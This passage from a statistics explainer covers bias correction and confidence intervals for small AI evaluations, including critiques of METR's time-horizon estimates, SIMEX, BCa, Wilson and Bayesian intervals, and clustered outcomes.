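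Other corrections also help. *A General Approach for Simulation-based Bias Correction in High Dimensional Settings* studied a similar model for counts, in which the MLE of the extra variation was seriously biased. An ordinary bootstrap reduced the bias. Another method removed nearly all of it, without increasing the root mean squared error, by searching for the parameter value whose simulated estimates average to the observed estimate.

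Estimating ρ precisely takes many clusters. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 for ρ and report that their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on structured tasks, but repeated runs of the same questions don't add clusters. With J questions and unlimited runs, the usual approximation for the standard error is ρ(1 − ρ)√(2/(J − 1)). At ρ = 0.5, this is 0.05 for the 50 FRAMES questions they used, and reaching 0.03 would take about 140 questions. The formula in their paper gives a standard error that shrinks to zero as runs are added, which can't be right when the number of questions is fixed.

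A rough value of ρ is still better than assuming independence. Suppose each cluster has ten outcomes and the true ρ is 0.1. A bootstrap that uses ρ = 0.05 removes about three quarters of the curvature bias, while one that assumes independence removes about half. When there are too few clusters to estimate ρ well, an evaluator can repeat the correction with several plausible values, perhaps taken from similar benchmarks, and report the range of results.

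Planning for many clusters helps even more. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks forty times each. Pass@k is an exception because its unbiased estimator needs at least k attempts at every task.

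## What if the fitted model is wrong, as with AI time horizons?

A parametric bootstrap simulates data from the fitted model, so it measures only the bias that would exist if that model were true. If the model is wrong, the correction can be too small, too large or applied to the wrong quantity, and the simulations will not show the error.

### Simulating from the wrong model

Suppose attack times follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 10 hours and a shape of 0.5, which means many attacks succeed quickly and a few take very long. An evaluator fits an exponential model to five of these times. The estimated rate, one over the sample mean, is 67% too high on average. But the bootstrap draws its times from an exponential distribution, so it gives a bias estimate of only 25%, and the corrected rate is still 25% too high on average. If the true shape is 2, the estimated rate is only 11% too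 high on average, but the bootstrap bias estimate is still 25%, so the corrected rate is 17% too low.

More data would fix the rate, because the sample mean converges to the true mean whatever the distribution, but other quantities would stay wrong. With a shape of 0.5, 25% of attacks succeed within the first hour, compared with 9.5% under an exponential distribution with the same mean. The fitted model would still give 9.5% after a million attack times, and the bootstrap estimate of bias would be close to zero.

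One partial remedy is to simulate data from one model and fit a different model to them. Drawing times from the gamma distribution and fitting an exponential model reveals the 67% bias. This shows how much bias a particular mistake would cause, but only if the evaluator thinks to test for it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is a useful test case because several people have re-estimated it with different models. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, describes the model as it stood a year later. The task suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks. Each AI system usually attempted each task eight times, although METR's methods and results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,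 gives six as the standard number.

If a task takes people a time t, the model gives the AI's probability of success as

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is ½ when t = h. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β).

METR fits h and β separately for each AI by maximizing a weighted log-likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, rather than 16 times. The weights are a rough allowance for the dependence between similar tasks, so the result isn't strictly an MLE.

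METR computes its confidence intervals by resampling task families, then tasks within families, then attempts, and refitting the logistic curve each time. This bootstrap doesn't assume that the logistic curve is true, but it fits the same type of curve to every resample. The interval therefore measures how much the task length at which the curve predicts 50% success would change with a different sample of tasks. It doesn't measure how far that prediction is from the task length at which the AI actually succeeds half the time.

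### Why the horizon is a delicate estimate

The log-odds of success can also be written as a − β log(t/c), where c is a reference task length and a is the log-odds of success on tasks of that length. Setting this to zero gives

h = c · e^(a/β)

The horizon is therefore the exponential of a ratio, and a small error in the slope can change it a lot. Barry's results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the analysis, imply a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Together these give a slope of about 0.6 and a success rate of 81% on one-hour tasks. If that success rate stayed the same, a slope of 0.5 would give a 50% horizon of 19 hours, and 0.7 would give 8 hours. For an AI that solves 55% of one-hour tasks, those slopes give horizons of 1.5 and 1.3 hours. As the slope approaches zero, the horizon of any AI that solves more than half of the reference tasks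 grows without limit.

The curvature argument shows how this produces bias. Choose c so that the errors in the estimates of a and β are uncorrelated, which puts it near the middle of the tasks that are informative about the AI. Then

variance of log ĥ ≈ {Var(â) + [log(h/c)]² Var(β̂)}/β²

curvature bias of log ĥ ≈ log(h/c) · Var(β̂)/β²

If the AI's horizon lies in the middle of the suite, h is close to c and the bias is nearly zero. If it lies near the longest tasks, almost all the informative tasks are shorter than the horizon, so h is well above c. Suppose h is eight times c and the slope's standard error is 20% of its value. The estimate of log h is then about 0.083 too high on average, or about 9% in hours. Exponentiating adds half the variance of log ĥ, which is at least another 9%. Biases in â and β̂ would alter these figures, though they partly cancel in the ratio.

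The published intervals have the shape the formula predicts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.3, so the interval is lopsided even on the log scale. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) gives an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

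The interval widths also allow a crude estimate of the bias. If the estimates of log h were normally distributed and the interval were as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, exponentiating would make the average estimated horizon about 23% too high. Kwa reports that the intervals for earlier models typically spanned a factor of two in each direction, which would imply a bias of about 6%. This part of the bias doesn't affect METR's trend line, which uses the logarithm of the horizon.

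No one appears to have published a measurement of this estimator's small-sample bias. Barry, Nguyen and Fithian and Zhao have all analysed the data closely, but none reports simulating many evaluations with a known horizon and comparing the average estimate with that horizon. Such a study could simulate data from a model with task families and correlated runs, then apply METR's whole procedure to each dataset. It would need to report medians, or the number of datasets discarded, because an AI that solves every task has no finite estimated horizon.

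### A penalty that flattened the curves

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software maximized ten times the weighted log-likelihood minus β². Barry describes the β² term as a mistake. It penalized steep slopes, so every fitted curve was slightly too shallow.

Flattening a curve rotates it around a point near the middle of the informative tasks, which lowers the 50% horizon of a weak AI and raises that of a strong one. Removing the penalty reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had also made the 80% horizons too low for AIs of all strengths. METR now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of ten, which makes the penalty negligible.

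A penalty can be justified. Firth's method also usually flattens logistic curves in small samples, but the strength of its penalty follows from the formula for first-order bias, whereas the strength of METR's penalty depended on an arbitrary constant.

A parametric bootstrap could have exposed this mistake. If METR had simulated outcomes from a fitted curve and refitted the curve to them with the penalty, the new slopes would have been flatter on average than the original. A bootstrap tests the estimator, which is where the fault was. It would not expose a wrong success curve in the model, because every simulated dataset would be generated from that curve.

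### Other reasonable curves

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail even these. Suppose the curve predicts a 99.9% success rate on ten easy attempts and one of them fails. Lowering the prediction to 97% makes those ten outcomes 23 times as probable. Maximum likelihood therefore flattens the whole curve to fit a few failures on short tasks, which raises a strong AI's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

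Barry tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The effect on the 50% horizon was large only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrained the right-hand side of its curve.

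Several other curves reduce this sensitivity. Barry tried one that never predicts more than 99.5% success, some that approach certainty more slowly, and some with no fixed formula. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

To compare the curves, Barry repeatedly left out one task family, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the results for the missing family. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AIs. Giving each AI its own slope makes the model more flexible, but apparently adds enough noise to make the predictions worse. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon is about 8.4 hours.

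METR has reasons to keep a simple curve. Kwa would prefer a flexible one that can only fall as tasks get longer, but says there are too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters. Computing time is also an obstacle, because reproducing METR's results already takes about 300,000 logistic fits.

The 80% horizon depends even more on the fitted model. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For one AI model, probably Opus 4.5, this gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. The second figure is lower because the hardest tasks reduce the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss at first took METR's method to describe tasks of average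 difficulty, but withdrew this after Kwa and Barry replied that it is closer to the random-task definition. Barry's Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

### Noise in the human times

METR's model treats the human time for each task as known, but that time is estimated from a few successful attempts or, for 29% of tasks, by an expert. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempt times are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

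This noise tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest AIs, because very long recorded times are disproportionately overestimates. Suppose the logarithms of the true times are normally distributed, and noise makes up a tenth of the variance of the logarithms of the recorded times. A task recorded at r times the average length then typically has a true length of r^0.9 times the average. An AI with a true horizon of 8 times the average will therefore succeed half the time on tasks recorded at 8^(1/0.9), or about 10, times the average. For the same reason, a horizon below the average task length is underestimated. Adding tasks doesn't reduce these biases if their times are equally noisy.

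To estimate the size of this effect, Barry used simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which works as follows:

1. Estimate the variance of the noise from tasks with several human times, or with both an estimate and a measured time.
2. Add further random noise to the recorded log times, with λ times that variance, and refit the model. Barry did this 200 times for each value of λ.
3. Fit a curve to show how the estimated horizon changes as λ grows.
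4. Extend the curve back to λ = −1, where the total noise would be zero.

Barry assumed that the horizon is proportional to e^(bλ), with b estimated from the simulations. For Opus 4.6, the extrapolated horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the original estimate. Under the same curve, doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 56%.

SIMEX and the parametric bootstrap both measure bias by simulating data and refitting the model. The bootstrap draws new successes and failures for the same human times, while SIMEX changes the times and keeps the original successes and failures. SIMEX targets a bias that doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows, so neither method can replace the other.

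The weak point of SIMEX is the extrapolation, since nobody can observe data with less noise than they have. In a straight-line regression with a true slope of 1, where noise makes up a fifth of the variance of the recorded explanatory variable, the estimated slope is 0.8 in a large sample. Doubling the noise variance lowers it to 0.667. Extending an exponential curve through these two points to zero noise gives 0.96 instead of 1, and other curves would give other answers.

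Barry's results were also very uncertain. When the simulations added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 95% range ran from no change in Opus 4.6's horizon to an increase of 150%. Barry concludes that correcting for noise may lower the horizon by 25% to 40%, but can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, capping all task lengths at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

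After the SIMEX adjustment, the choice of curve mattered much less. Four curves gave horizons of about 6.8 to 7.9 hours, compared with about 8.4 to 12 hours before the adjustment. Some of the difference between curves may therefore come from noise in the human task times.

Zhao points out another difficulty with SIMEX, which assumes that each recorded time is the true time plus independent noise. An expert might instead give a typical time for that kind of task, with the true times scattered around it. This is called Berkson error, and it does not move the 50% point of a symmetric success curve. Adding noise still makes the SIMEX curve rise, however, so the method would correct a bias that isn't there. In Zhao's example with noise levels close to Barry's, SIMEX over-corrected a related quantity based on repeated runs by 5.5% and 9.9%.

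Another error in the human times probably works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which resembles dropping red-team runs that reached the time limit. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa also expects this change to increase task lengths, but says people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

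### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Both of METR's logistic models assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed this assumption in two models. The first keeps the shared slope but replaces log t with a smooth function f(log t) that never decreases and is estimated from the data. The second, the random-effects model described earlier, uses the same type of function for a task's average difficulty.

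They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a model fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, one of which tests the 50% horizon itself by counting failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. Both new models scored better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures, and that curve scored better than METR's on 11. For most individual AIs, though, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

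The fitted function is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AIs on average. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A flat stretch also makes the horizon harder to estimate, because calculating the horizon means inverting the function, so a small change in an AI's estimated ability there produces a large change in its horizon.

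The new models substantially changed the estimates for six AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the new curves were almost the same as the logistic ones.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with their second model's ability scores, each of which summarizes an AI's results on the whole suite. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the second model's own horizons did. A wrong model's estimates can still measure something useful, though not necessarily the quantity they are named after. METR's figures may be better measures of general ability on these tasks than of the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

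### Different mechanisms behind the same curve

Even a curve that fits perfectly doesn't reveal what produced it. Suppose an AI makes fatal errors at a constant rate of λ per minute of human work, so that it completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt). If λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate is

∫ e^(−λt) · he^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

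This is METR's curve with a slope of 1. The same curve would appear if the AI always solved some tasks and never solved others, and the share it could solve fell as tasks got longer. METR's page reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

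Zhao proves a more general result for a model in which the error rate can change during a task and some tasks are harder throughout. The change follows a Weibull distribution with shape k, and the error rate rises when k is above 1. Any k at least as large as the slope β can produce exactly the same success curve. With a slope of 0.6, like the one for Opus 4.6, the error rate could therefore be falling, constant or rising during a task.

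Repeated runs can help distinguish these possibilities. With a slope of 0.8 and tasks exactly as long as the horizon, the probability that two runs of the same task both succeed is 33% if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1, 43% if k = 2, and 50% if the AI always or never solves each task. A bootstrap that simulates independent runs at the curve's success rate would give 25%, so its estimate of pass^k would be wrong even if the curve were exactly right.

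Repeated runs can be used to identify k only if its model holds and runs of the same task are independent. For k to describe what happens during a task, the early steps of a long task must also be no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving an AI chains of 24 or 48 calculations with the same first 24 steps. The AI got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short chain but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

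In Zhao's main analysis of METR's newer dataset, the error rate appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest AIs. When Zhao used only the tasks with measured human times, it appeared to rise for none of them. So we can't tell from the success curve whether an AI would do better if someone divided a long task into shorter parts.

### How the errors compare with the intervals

For Opus 4.6, each of Barry's changes gives a result inside METR's 95% interval:

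| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | New horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | 7.8 or more |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | Down by 10–15% | 10–11 |
| Adjusting for noise with SIMEX | Down by 25–40% | 7–9 |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Down by 40% | 7.2 |
| METR's 95% interval, for comparison | 56% lower to 450% higher | 5.3–66 |

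The last of these changes shows how much a few tasks can matter. Of the 228 tasks, 34 have public versions. Leaving these out lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, compared with a change of 5% to 10% for most other models. The drop is mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of long research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop just reflects the small number of tasks.

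Each result lies inside the interval, but this is only partly reassuring because the changes can add up. When Barry left out the public tasks and also adjusted for noise, the four curves gave horizons between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, at the bottom of the interval. The interval is also wide because the suite has few long tasks. Adding similar tasks would narrow it without making the curve or the human times more accurate, so errors in them would matter relatively more. These errors already exceed the interval for some of the weaker AIs in Nguyen and Fithian's analysis.

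These errors affect the growth rate less than the individual horizons. Most of them move many AIs' horizons in the same direction, which changes the height of the trend line more than its slope. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

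Forecasts are less secure. Moss found that four growth curves fitted the past data about equally well. The average predicted date for a horizon of 125 years was July 2032 with steady exponential growth and December 2029 with accelerating growth.

### METR's latest estimates

By May 2026, the strongest models were too capable for the suite to measure well. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

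METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. It also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

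Barry's percentages describe the earlier suite and may not apply to the new one. The new suite's longer tasks should make the horizons of the strongest AIs less sensitive to the slope, because those horizons are no longer so close to the length of its longest tasks. But it is hard to measure how long people need for such tasks. In a reply to Moss, Barry said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks in the earlier suite had measured human times. If most of the new long tasks also rely on estimated times, noise in the human times could become a larger source of error than the shape of the curve.

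## What interval should accompany a corrected estimate?

A corrected estimate still needs an interval to show how far it may be from the true value. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure designed to produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. The procedure's coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain it. A 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a prior.

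In the running example, the Cox-Snell correction lowers the estimated attack rate from 0.167 to 0.133 per hour, and the other correction lowers it to 0.125. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.054 to 0.341, so the Cox-Snell correction moves the estimate by only 12% of the interval's width.

### The exact interval for the attack rate

Multiplying an exponential time by 2λ gives a variable that follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom add up over independent times, so for five times with total S, 2λS has 10 degrees of freedom whatever λ is. Such a variable lies between 3.247 and 20.483 with probability 95%. Setting S to 30 and solving for λ gives

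3.247/60 = 0.054 and 20.483/60 = 0.341

Taking reciprocals of these limits gives an exact interval for the mean time, from 2.9 to 18.5 hours. The exact intervals for the rate and the mean time are consistent with each other, unlike the corrected estimates shown earlier.

The interval depends on the stopping rule. If the team had scheduled 30 hours in advance and seen five successes, the upper limit would be the success rate at which five or fewer successes occur 2.5% of the time. That limit is 0.389, compared with 0.341 under the stopping rule the team used.

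### Why the percentile interval repeats the bias

The simplest bootstrap interval takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated estimates. The simulated times have a rate of 0.167, so S*/3 follows the chi-squared distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, where S* is the total of five simulated times. Each simulated estimate is 5/S*, or 1.667 divided by a chi-squared variable, and the percentiles are

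1.667/20.483 = 0.081 and 1.667/3.247 = 0.513

This percentile interval contains the true rate only about 90% of the time, and when it misses, it is nearly always too high. The MLE already tends to be too high, and the simulated estimates average another 25% above it, so the interval includes the bias twice.

The percentile interval also has its long tail on the wrong side. The percentiles describe where estimates would fall if the true rate were 0.167, but a confidence interval should contain the true rates that could plausibly have produced an estimate of 0.167. A high estimate is quite likely even when the true rate is low, so the interval should extend further down and less far up than the percentile interval does.

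For this model, the remedy is to divide the square of the MLE by each percentile. This gives the exact interval, from 0.0278/0.513 = 0.054 to 0.0278/0.081 = 0.341. The division reflects the percentiles around the MLE on the log scale. It works whenever the ratio of the estimate to the true value has the same distribution for every true value, which also holds for the Weibull shape without a time limit. Reflecting on the ordinary scale gives −0.18 to 0.25, and intervals built this way cover the true rate only 87% of the time.

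### Bootstrapping the corrected estimator

Shifting an existing interval down by the estimated bias can reduce its coverage. The usual normal approximation, the MLE plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.021 to 0.313 and covers the true rate 95.6% of the time. Subtracting the estimated bias of 0.033 gives −0.013 to 0.279 and lowers the coverage to 92.0%. When the normal interval misses the true rate, it is usually too low, and shifting it down makes such misses more common.

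A better approach is to treat the correction as part of the estimator:

1. Simulate a dataset from the fitted model.
2. Calculate its MLE and apply the whole correction to it.
3. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected estimates.

With the Cox-Snell correction, this gives an interval of 0.065 to 0.411, with 94.5% coverage. If the correction also uses a bootstrap, each simulated dataset needs its own set of simulations.

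The good coverage is partly luck. The interval lies entirely above the true rate 4.9% of the time and entirely below it only 0.6% of the time, so the upper limit is still further from the estimate than it needs to be. Simulating from the corrected rate of 0.133 instead of the MLE gives an interval of 0.052 to 0.329, which has almost the same coverage (94.6%) but misses more evenly on both sides.

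### What "bias-corrected" bootstrap intervals correct

Evaluation software often offers a "bias-corrected and accelerated" (BCa) interval. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), for example, lists it beside the percentile interval. BCa keeps the MLE and the simulated estimates but changes which percentiles become the interval's limits. Despite its name, it doesn't subtract a bias from the estimate.

As DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, explain, the method needs two numbers. The first, z₀, measures median bias. It is the normal quantile for the share of simulated estimates below the MLE. For the attack rate this share is 44%, so z₀ is −0.150. The second, the acceleration a, measures how quickly the standard error changes with the parameter. Here it is a sixth of the skewness of the score, or −0.149. The limits are then the percentiles

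Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

where Φ converts a normal quantile into a probability and z is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper.

The older BC interval sets a to zero. It uses the 1.2nd and 95.2nd percentiles, which give 0.073 to 0.427. BCa uses the 0.06th and 89.9th, and matches the exact interval to three decimal places:

| Interval for the attack rate | Limits (per hour) | Coverage | Too high | Too low |
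|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.054 to 0.341 | 95.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Normal approximation | 0.021 to 0.313 | 95.6% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Percentile | 0.081 to 0.513 | 89.8% | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| Percentile, corrected estimator | 0.065 to 0.411 | 94.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| BC | 0.073 to 0.427 | 92.3% | 7.3% | 0.4% |
| BCa | 0.054 to 0.341 | 95.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

DiCiccio and Efron suggest about 2,000 simulated datasets for BCa. That is too few here, because only about one of the 2,000 estimates would fall below the 0.06th percentile, and the lower limit would depend on that one estimate. With 100,000 datasets, about 60 estimates would fall below the limit.

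The R function *bcajack2* reports the bias correction z₀ for the interval separately from the bias-corrected estimate 2θ̂ − θ̄*. An evaluator can report both, but should say which one "bias-corrected" refers to.

### Intervals for success counts

A success rate from a fixed number of independent trials needs no bias correction but still needs an interval. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every success rate that an exact test would not reject. For s successes in n trials, its lower limit is the rate at which s or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which s or fewer would. These limits are also quantiles of beta distributions:

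- lower limit: the 2.5% quantile of Beta(s, n − s + 1)
- upper limit: the 97.5% quantile of Beta(s + 1, n − s)

For 3 successes in 10 trials, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 6.7% to 65.2%. Its coverage is never below 95% but is often higher, because the number of successes can take only a few values.

A uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely, gives the posterior distribution Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). Its middle 95% runs from 10.9% to 61.0%. The Wilson interval is almost the same, 10.8% to 60.3%. It comes from a normal approximation that uses the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one.

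The exact interval also depends on the stopping rule. After nine failures and then a success, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.3% to 44.5% if the evaluator had planned ten attempts. If the evaluator had planned to test until the first success, the corresponding exact interval is 0.3% to 33.6%. The uniform prior gives 2.3% to 41.3% under either plan.

BCa is a poor choice for small counts. According to the documentation for bootBCa, another R package, the interval becomes erratic when the estimator takes few distinct values. If one of ten trials succeeds, 35% of simulated datasets have fewer successes and 39% have the same number. Counting the ties as below the estimate moves z₀ from −0.39 to 0.63, which reverses the direction of the adjustment.

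### How intervals perform in small AI evaluations

Many AI evaluations report an interval of the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well it works with few observations. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate.

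Even with 100 observations, the 95% CLT intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Percentile bootstrap intervals also covered it too rarely, although each used 10,000 resamples. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior performed well at every sample size.

CLT and bootstrap intervals miss the true rate too often mainly because they shrink to a single point when every trial has the same result and the estimated standard error is zero. With ten trials and a true rate of 10%, the CLT interval's coverage is only 65%, and nearly all its misses come from samples with no successes.

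The simulation favours the Bayesian interval, because a credible interval has exactly the right average coverage when the true values come from its own prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true rates from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but this problem shrank quickly with more data, and their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the CLT intervals.

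A later and larger test supports the main finding. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compared intervals at 12 true success rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets per setting. The average coverage of the 95% intervals was:

| Interval | 15 trials | 30 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
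| BCa bootstrap | 68% | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 97% | 94% | 95% | 95% |

The first three rows look especially bad because seven of the 12 true rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. On small samples drawn from real benchmarks, the percentile bootstrap did better, with 86% coverage at 15 questions, but the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both reached 96%. The paper strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples of fewer than 100 observations. That advice applies to resampling scores that lie between fixed limits, so it doesn't rule out a parametric bootstrap for attack times, where BCa can be nearly exact.

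The two studies disagree about how to compare two AI systems on the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model of the paired answers. In the later study, a simple formula by Bonett and Price had worst-case coverage of 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian model, and produced fewer false positives.

### When the outcomes form clusters

Most of these intervals assume independent trials. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups of related difficulty. With few data, even CLT intervals that adjust for this grouping contained the true value less often than they should. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size, and the researchers knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative.

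Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested one. It puts an adjusted sample size into the Wilson formula:

n* = (n/D) · (1.96/t)²

Here D is the design effect, and t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. The second factor accounts for the fact that the variation between clusters is estimated imprecisely when there are few of them.

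Suppose ten testers make ten attacks each and 30 of the 100 succeed. Treating the attacks as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 21.9% to 39.6%. If outcomes from the same tester have a correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect D is 1.9 and the critical value t, with 9 degrees of freedom, is 2.26. The effective sample size n* is then 39.5, and the interval widens to 18.0% to 45.5%.

Anglin simulated classifiers with an average accuracy of 90% and a ρ of about 0.1, tested on roughly 30 texts per person. Resampling whole people gave less than 90% coverage with fewer than 20 people. With 20 people, adding one artificial person with one success and one failure raised coverage to only 91.7%. Resampling texts within people as well gave 94.7%. Resampling texts slightly overstates the variance, but here the extra width made up for having few people. With only about three texts per person, it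 made the intervals too wide.

The Clopper-Pearson interval needs a whole number of independent trials, so Kaur advises against calculating it from an effective sample size. Kaur recommends reporting the Clopper-Pearson interval calculated from the original counts, along with an interval from a model that includes the clusters, such as the beta-binomial.

### Bayesian intervals and their priors

A Bayesian analysis produces an estimate and an interval in one step, with no separate bias correction. The cost is that with few data the answer depends heavily on the prior. For the five attack times, common choices give:

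| Prior for the attack rate | Posterior mean (per hour) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys (proportional to 1/λ) | 0.167 | 0.054 to 0.341 |
| Flat in the rate | 0.200 | 0.073 to 0.389 |
| Flat in the mean time | 0.133 | 0.036 to 0.292 |
| Worth two successes in 80 hours | 0.064 | 0.026 to 0.119 |

The Jeffreys prior reproduces the exact confidence interval. Its posterior mean is the MLE and its posterior peak is the Cox-Snell estimate, so either estimate can summarize the same posterior. The two flat priors show that no prior is neutral on every scale. The last prior, which might represent experience with earlier systems, adds 80 hours to the 30 hours of new data, so it largely determines the result.

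When every trial fails, the prior matters even more. After no successes in ten trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 24% with a uniform prior and 17% with the Jeffreys prior. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, whose mean is 1%, the bound is 2.7%. The bound under that prior was already 3.0% before any testing, so the trials barely changed it. An evaluator should therefore publish the bounds calculated with and without the trial data.

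*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes using earlier evidence as a prior where this is justified, and calling two systems different only if their intervals don't overlap. The overlap rule is stricter than it looks, because when two systems perform equally and their estimates are equally precise, independent and roughly normal, their 95% intervals fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference between the systems would detect more real differences.

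With many tasks or topics, the data can help choose the prior. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) combines a system's observed accuracy on a topic with a prediction from its results on other topics, using weights that vary by topic. This substantially reduced the MSE and gave narrower intervals than observed accuracy alone, with coverage still close to the intended level. Hierarchical models such as HiBayES similarly borrow information across topics, but they still need a prior for how much the topics differ.

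### Checking a correction before using it

No correction or interval is best for every design, so an evaluator should test the planned method on simulated data first:

1. Write down the actual design, including the number of tasks and testers, attempts per task, time limits and the stopping rule.
2. Choose a plausible range of true values. The limits of the uncorrected interval are a reasonable start. Include several values of ρ and at least one model that differs from the one used for fitting.
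3. Simulate at least 1,000 datasets for each combination, with the real clusters and stopping rule.
4. Apply the whole analysis to each dataset, including the rule for infinite or impossible estimates.
5. Compare the bias, MSE and coverage with and without the correction. Count the intervals that are too high and too low separately.

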